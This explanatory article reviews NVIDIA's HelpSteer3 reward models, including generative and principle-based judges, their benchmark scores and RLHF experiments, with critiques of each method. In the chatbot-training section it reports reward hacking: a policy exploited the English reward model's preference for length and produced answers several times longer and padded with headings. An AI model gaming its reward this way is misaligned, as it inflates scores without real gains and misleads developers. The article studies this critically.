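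Style may also explain why the model trained only on Code preferences judged code less accurately than the model trained only on STEM preferences. The Code model scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code section and 54.8% on JudgeBench's, compared with 68.5% and 66.7% for the STEM model. In both tests, the better program is the one that works, whereas NVIDIA had told its Code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well. The RM-Bench problems come from a collection whose solutions often lack comments, and the JudgeBench problems come from LiveCodeBench, which also evaluates only correctness. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest combining the Code subset with other data that focus on correctness. This is reasonable, but they did not test how well the Code model judges readable, well-commented software, so any benefit there remains a hypothesis.

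### Training a chatbot with the reward models

Wang and colleagues then used the reward models for RLHF, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the policy. They used the same kind of algorithm as for the Edit model, comparing the rewards of four answers to each prompt. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't affect this comparison, so it doesn't matter that scores for different prompts are on different scales. They also added a penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

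The team ran the experiment with the English model, the Multilingual model and the 2024 predecessor. They tested the results on Arena Hard, MT Bench and WildBench (a set of 1,024 varied requests from real users).

| Reward model | Arena Hard (95% interval) | MT Bench | WildBench | Characters per MT Bench answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.4 (59.9–64.9) | 8.29 | 52.5 | 1,828 |
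| English | 87.0 (85.7–88.3) | 9.24 | 60.0 | 6,920 |
| Multilingual | 69.8 (67.9–71.9) | 8.81 | 55.5 | 1,830 |
| 2024 predecessor | 80.7 (79.0–82.6) | 9.04 | 58.9 | 2,310 |

The English reward model produced the policy with the highest scores on all three tests. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues point out that this policy beat GPT-4o (May 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) on each of them, though its lead over GPT-4o on WildBench was only 60.0 to 59.3. GPT-4o was clearly ahead on data analysis, which the team attributes to a lack of similar tasks in HelpSteer3-Preference.

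The policy's answers also became almost four times as long on MT Bench. On Arena Hard they grew from about 3,000 to 10,200 characters, and the average number of headings rose from 0.6 to 9. Preferred answers in the English training subsets averaged about 1,800 to 2,300 characters, so the English model was scoring answers far longer than most it had learned from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy exploited the English model's preference for length. Training with the Multilingual model caused no such growth, and answers on Arena Hard and WildBench became slightly shorter.

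It is hard to tell how much of the English model's gain reflects better answers, because an AI judge may also favor longer ones and the published scores do not correct for length. AlpacaEval 2.0 does, but the team had replaced it with WildBench because they considered many of its prompts too simple. The run with the 2024 predecessor raised the Arena Hard score by 18.3 points while answers grew by 18%, so a large gain doesn't require such long answers. The run with the English model scored another 6.3 points higher, with answers nearly three times as long as those from the predecessor run.

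Wang and colleagues defend the long answers with an example in which a user asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The starting policy wrote a tune that got stuck repeating the same two notes. After training with the English model, the policy explained the notation, wrote a tune called "Misty Morn", described it line by line, recommended software for playing it and gave tips on composing. Wang and colleagues argue that skipping unneeded material takes users less effort than asking a follow-up question, and that beginners may welcome the explanations. They accept that not everyone will find all of it useful.

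The argument is weaker if the extra material is wrong. The answer sets the default note length to an eighth note but then describes the final "A4" as a whole note. It is four eighth notes, or a half note, and a beginner would be the reader least likely to notice the mistake.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward models, because the policies differed in their training prompts and in how long they trained. The team trained each policy on the same prompts as its reward model, so the policy paired with the Multilingual model was trained on multilingual prompts and then tested mostly in English. The team used the policy from step 430 with the English model, step 90 with the Multilingual model, and step 100 with the 2024 predecessor.

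The learning rates were different because the policy collapsed around step 140 in the first run with the English model, which used the same rate as the runs with the other two reward models. The team started again at 40% of that rate. The checkpoints it chose from the other runs came before step 140, so they do not show whether those policies would have stayed stable for longer.

The 2024 predecessor has a much stronger style bias than the English model on RM-Bench, falling from 92.2% on easy pairs to 48.0% on hard ones. Yet its policy's answers grew far less, so bias in the reward model alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The English model's policy trained for more than four times as many steps, which may have given it more opportunity to exploit the reward model's weakness.

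A developer choosing among these reward models by RM-Bench score alone would have picked the Multilingual model, which produced the weakest policy on all three tests. The 2024 predecessor scored almost 12 points lower on RM-Bench but produced a much better policy. *RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation between its scores and the performance of policies trained with a reward model, and recommends the benchmark for choosing one. Three runs with different prompts and training lengths can't refute that correlation, especially if the judges favored longer answers.

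## May 2025 to 2026: generative reward models, stated principles and later tests

The English and Multilingual models score answers without explaining the scores. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues also trained generative reward models (GenRMs), which write an assessment before giving a score. NVIDIA released the main one, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM, on 27 June. It builds on Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, the reasoning model that had drafted the answers for NVIDIA's highest Arena Hard score.

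### How the 49B model judges and learns

The model takes a conversation and one or two candidate answers. It reasons first, then writes a short analysis of each answer and scores its helpfulness from 1 to 5. For a pair, it also gives a ranking from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better), matching the six steps of the annotators' scale.

In an example from NVIDIA, a user asks for 1+2 and the candidate answers are "1+2=4" and "1+2=3". The model scores them 2 and 4, respectively, and gives a ranking of 6. In its analysis, it describes the wrong answer as on topic but otherwise mostly unhelpful.

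The team trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), following DeepSeek's earlier generative reward model, DeepSeek-GRM. As in the Edit model's training, the algorithm compares the rewards of several outputs, here eight judgments of the same answers. For a pair, the reward is

reward = −|h₁ − H₁| − |h₂ − H₂| − |k − K| − 100 × F,

where h₁ and h₂ are the model's helpfulness scores, k is its ranking, and H₁, H₂ and K are the corresponding human values. F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. For a single answer, only the error in its helpfulness score and the format penalty count.

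Suppose people had scored the two sums 1 and 5, with a ranking of 6. A judgment of 2, 4 and 6 would earn −1 − 1 − 0 = −2, while a judgment of 3, 4 and 4 would earn −2 − 1 − 2 = −5, so training would favour the first. Errors in the numbers can subtract at most 13 points, which is less than the penalty for a broken format.

The reward does not depend on the written analysis, so faulty reasoning that ends in the right numbers receives the same reward as sound reasoning. The analysis therefore may not reliably explain the score.

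### Why the base model mattered

Wang and colleagues first tried to train a generative model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the base of their scalar models, but did not succeed. Trained on all four HelpSteer3 subsets, it scored 72.5% on RM-Bench and 53.4% on JudgeBench. The 49B reasoning model scored 82.7% and 75.1% after training on the same data. The gap was widest on multi-step problems. On JudgeBench's reasoning pairs, the 70B model scored 45.9% and the 49B model scored 73.5%. The 70B model was slightly ahead on RM-Bench's safety section.

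The scalar model with the 70B base and the same data had scored 78.5% and 68.9%. It did better than the generative version, so writing an assessment first did not help by itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a base model that already reasons before answering. They published no results for a scalar model built on the 49B base, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the base alone.

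### Results and cost

The team also tried averaging the scores from 32 separate judgments of the same answers.

| Training data for the 49B model | RM-Bench, one judgment | RM-Bench, average of 32 | JudgeBench, one judgment | JudgeBench, average of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four HelpSteer3 subsets | 82.7% | 84.0% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| General, STEM and Code | 82.8% | 84.1% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| Multilingual | 84.2% | 85.5% | 72.3% | 76.3% |
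| HelpSteer2-Preference | 81.7% | 83.4% | 72.0% | 75.7% |

The best scores with one judgment are 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, and they come from different models. The best scores with averaged judgments, 85.5% and 78.6%, also come from different models. The model trained on all four subsets scores higher than the one trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, by 1.0 point on RM-Bench and 3.1 points on JudgeBench.

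The released generative models don't follow the naming of the scalar models. NVIDIA describes Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM as a judge of English conversations, but the scores it lists are those of the model trained on all four subsets. NVIDIA also lists the same number of training pairs for it as for the Select model, which was trained on all four. The version with "Multilingual" in its name has the scores of the model trained only on the multilingual subset.

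With one judgment each, the best generative models beat the best scalar ones by 1.8 points on RM-Bench and 1.4 on JudgeBench, though the JudgeBench lead is only five pairs out of 350. The gain also varies by task. Among models trained on the Multilingual subset, the generative one scored higher than the scalar one on RM-Bench's math section (91.9% against 82.4%) but lower on chat (77.2% against 86.2%).

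The generative approach also seems to reduce the effect of style, although the figures from May don't show this. On hard pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or more formatted, those figures were 71.9% for the scalar model trained on all subsets and 71.2% for its generative counterpart. In September, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) listed 64.2% for the same scalar model. The later figure is more credible, because the easy, normal and hard scores should average to the overall score, and with the earlier figure they don't. By the later figure, the generative model is 7 points better on hard pairs.

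Averaging 32 judgments helped most with reasoning. The score of the model trained on all subsets rose from 73.5% to 83.7% on JudgeBench's reasoning pairs but only from 71.2% to 72.3% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, and it fell slightly on general knowledge. This would be expected if averaging cancels random errors in reasoning but not a consistent preference for style or a gap in the model's knowledge.

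These gains require far more computation. Training the generative model on all four subsets took 3,264 hours (136 days) on a machine with eight H100 processors, while the scalar model took 30 hours on the same data. A single judgment needs more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score, and averaging 32 judgments multiplies that by 32. Wang and colleagues considered generative models much less practical than scalar ones for RLHF and recommended them for small evaluations.

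### Turning comments into principles

A preference label records which of two answers someone preferred, but not why. On some forums readers vote for the funniest comment and on others for the most correct one, so a reward model trained on both kinds of vote has no clear criterion for scoring answers. A program that checks answers has a clear criterion, but it covers few tasks and may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours".

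Wang and colleagues introduced Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF) in September 2025 to combine the breadth of human feedback with a clear criterion. The reward model receives a prompt, an answer and a principle, such as "clarity", and judges whether the answer satisfies the principle. The team chose yes-or-no judgments because people find it hard to agree on degrees, such as whether an answer is concise or very concise.

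The training data come from the human comments in HelpSteer3-Feedback.

1. DeepSeek V3, a large language model, lists the principles in each comment. For each one it quotes supporting text and marks the principle as met, unmet or partly met. A comment that some code would be better with inline comments yields "includes inline comments: no".
2. Filters remove principles whose quotation doesn't appear in the comment (2.2%) and those marked as partly met (13.8%). They also remove "helpfulness", because every comment opens with a verdict on it.
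3. A principle survives only if every other annotator of that answer raised a similar one. Another model measures similarity of meaning, so "accuracy" can match "correctness".

These steps cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. If matching principles from different annotators are counted only once, about 33,000 remain, with 1,414 different wordings. Clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common themes.

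Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles against the original comments. A majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases. The volunteers agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.447, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that some comments can be read in more than one way.

### Scoring with a principle

The scalar version, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle, starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It produces only one token, "Yes" or "No", and its reward is

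reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

In an example from NVIDIA (2025), the principle is "correctness" and the question is 1+1. The answer "1+1=2" scores 4.875 and "1+1=3" scores −4.875. If the model puts almost all its probability on "Yes" and "No", a score of 4.875 means a 99.2% chance of "Yes". Zero means even odds, so a single score can be interpreted on its own, unlike a Bradley-Terry reward.

NVIDIA (2025) released a generative version, Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle, at the same time in October. It is based on Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-32B and reasons about the answer before giving its yes-or-no judgment. Its reward uses the same formula. Training took 512 hours on an eight-processor machine, less than a sixth of the time for the 49B model trained on all subsets.

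Because RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness, the team also built PrincipleBench to test other qualities. HelpSteer3's annotators had ticked boxes for faults such as repetition, irrelevant material and the wrong language, but NVIDIA hadn't published these labels. PrincipleBench uses 487 pairs from data the team kept out of training. In each pair, all three annotators agreed that one answer met a principle and the other did not.

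The comparison included three generative models from other research groups: RewardAnything, RM-R1 and R3.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scalar** | | | |
| Principle model, 70B | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Bradley-Terry, all HelpSteer3 subsets | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| English model | 79.9% | 73.7% | 89.7% |
| 2024 predecessor | 70.7% | 66.9% | 87.5% |
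| **Generative** | | | |
| Principle model, 32B | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| 49B GenRM, all HelpSteer3 subsets | 82.7% | 75.1% | 82.1% |
| RewardAnything, 8B | 83.1% | 62.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-R1, 32B | 83.9% | 66.0% | 73.9% |
| R3, 14B | 84.9% | 60.9% | 67.2% |

The generative principle model ranked first on JudgeBench as of 24 September 2025. It judged about two more pairs correctly than the previous best model, which scored 80.9%.

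Part of its advantage over the other generative models comes from judging each answer separately. Models that read both answers together can favour an answer because of its position, and they get credit on JudgeBench only if they choose the correct answer in both orders. RewardAnything scored 77.1% when the correct answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

### How much the choice of principle matters

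Wang and colleagues gave the principle models a different principle for each category of test, such as "correctness of answer" for math. For RM-Bench's safety prompts, they used "safety compliance" when the correct response was to refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it was to help. The principle therefore indicated whether the correct response was a refusal, which a developer scoring answers to new prompts would not know in advance.

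The team describes its principles as the ones that best fit each category, so its use of "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's logical reasoning pairs is also hard to explain. If the team picked any principle by trying several and comparing scores, the published results would be somewhat too high.

The team also tested the scalar version with one principle, "accuracy of information", for every task. It scored 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench. Its lead over the Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers fell from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench, where the scalar version also scored below the English model. These smaller leads are better estimates of what RLBFF adds when nobody chooses a principle for each kind of task. The team did not publish the same test for the generative version.

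On PrincipleBench, every scalar model outscored every generative one. Wang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on math and code leads reasoning models to focus on correctness and give less weight to repetition or clarity.

However, PrincipleBench is a weak test of whether a model follows the stated principle. The English model cannot take a principle as input, but it scored 89.7%, about nine pairs behind the scalar principle model. In most pairs, the answer that met the principle must also have been the one a general reward model would prefer. A harder test would include answers that meet the stated principle but are worse overall. NVIDIA's models also have an advantage over other groups' models because their training data came from the same kinds of prompts and annotators as the benchmark.

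The benchmark includes a small test in languages other than English. On the multilingual pairs, the English model scored 84.2%, the Bradley-Terry model trained on all subsets scored 90.5%, and the scalar principle model scored 93.7%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 95 pairs, which would put the first two models six pairs apart. The 49B GenRM scored only 78.9%, even though its training data included the Multilingual subset. The team did not include the scalar Multilingual model in this comparison.

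NVIDIA's own researchers ran all these tests of its models. They had already stopped using RewardBench, so they gave no RewardBench scores for the scalar or generative models trained on HelpSteer3. These models therefore can't be compared directly with their 2024 predecessor, which scored 94.1% on that benchmark.

### Training a chatbot with principles

The team then used the generative principle model to train Qwen3-32B. Each training prompt came with a principle from the human comments. Qwen3-32B generated four answers to each prompt without being given the principle, and the reward model scored them against it. For comparison, the team also trained Qwen3-32B with the Bradley-Terry model.

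| Model | MT Bench | Arena Hard v2 (95% interval) | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 9.38 | 44.0 (42.4–45.5) | 67.6 |
| Trained with the generative principle model | 9.50 | 55.6 (54.0–57.0) | 70.3 |
| Trained with the Bradley-Terry model | 9.45 | 47.5 (46.1–49.2) | 67.4 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 9.26 | 50.0 (reference) | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 8.93 | 54.2 (52.2–56.0) | 65.5 |
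| DeepSeek R1 | 9.49 | 57.4 (55.4–59.4) | 64.2 |

The trained policy roughly matched the three commercial reasoning models, although o3-mini scored higher on WildBench. At September 2025 prices, even the cheapest of the three, R1, cost about 25 times as much per token as Qwen3-32B.

The policy clearly leads the Bradley-Terry version on Arena Hard v2, but the cause is uncertain. One reward model used both reasoning and principles while the other used neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The Arena Hard scores also aren't corrected for length or formatting. Wang and colleagues rejected the official correction because it depends on which other models' results are stored on the user's computer. In their rerun, the correction gave R1 a score of 50.1, compared with 58.0 on the official leaderboard.

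A second experiment used the scalar principle model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The trained policy scored 9.17 on MT Bench and 59.2 on WildBench, slightly below the same policy trained with the English model, even though the English model had scored lower than the scalar principle model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The far longer answers in the earlier run with the English model may explain the difference.

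### The judges behind Nemotron 3

By December 2025 NVIDIA was using a generative reward model for RLHF despite the extra compute it needs. NVIDIA (2025) released Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM on 15 December and had used it to train Nemotron 3 Nano. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes Nano as a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. Nano has about 30 billion parameters in total, so the reward model is nearly eight times as large.

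The judge starts from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 and gives the same two kinds of score as the 49B model. NVIDIA trained it on samples from HelpSteer3, on a public set of human preferences from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, and on additional safety preferences. It scored 87.3% on RM-Bench and 87.4% on JudgeBench, where the 49B model scored about 12 points lower. The larger base and the extra data may explain much of that difference. Style still affected its judgments. It scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's easy pairs but 77.4% on the hard ones, where the 32B principle model had reached 83.4%.

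For the larger Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA trained another judge from the same base and released it on 11 March 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), the judge's training data again included HelpSteer3 and the LMArena preferences, with more chat and safety examples.

On 4 June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) released the judge it had used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. The judge scores and ranks pairs of responses as the 49B model does, and it can also evaluate them against principles the user supplies, as the RLBFF models do.
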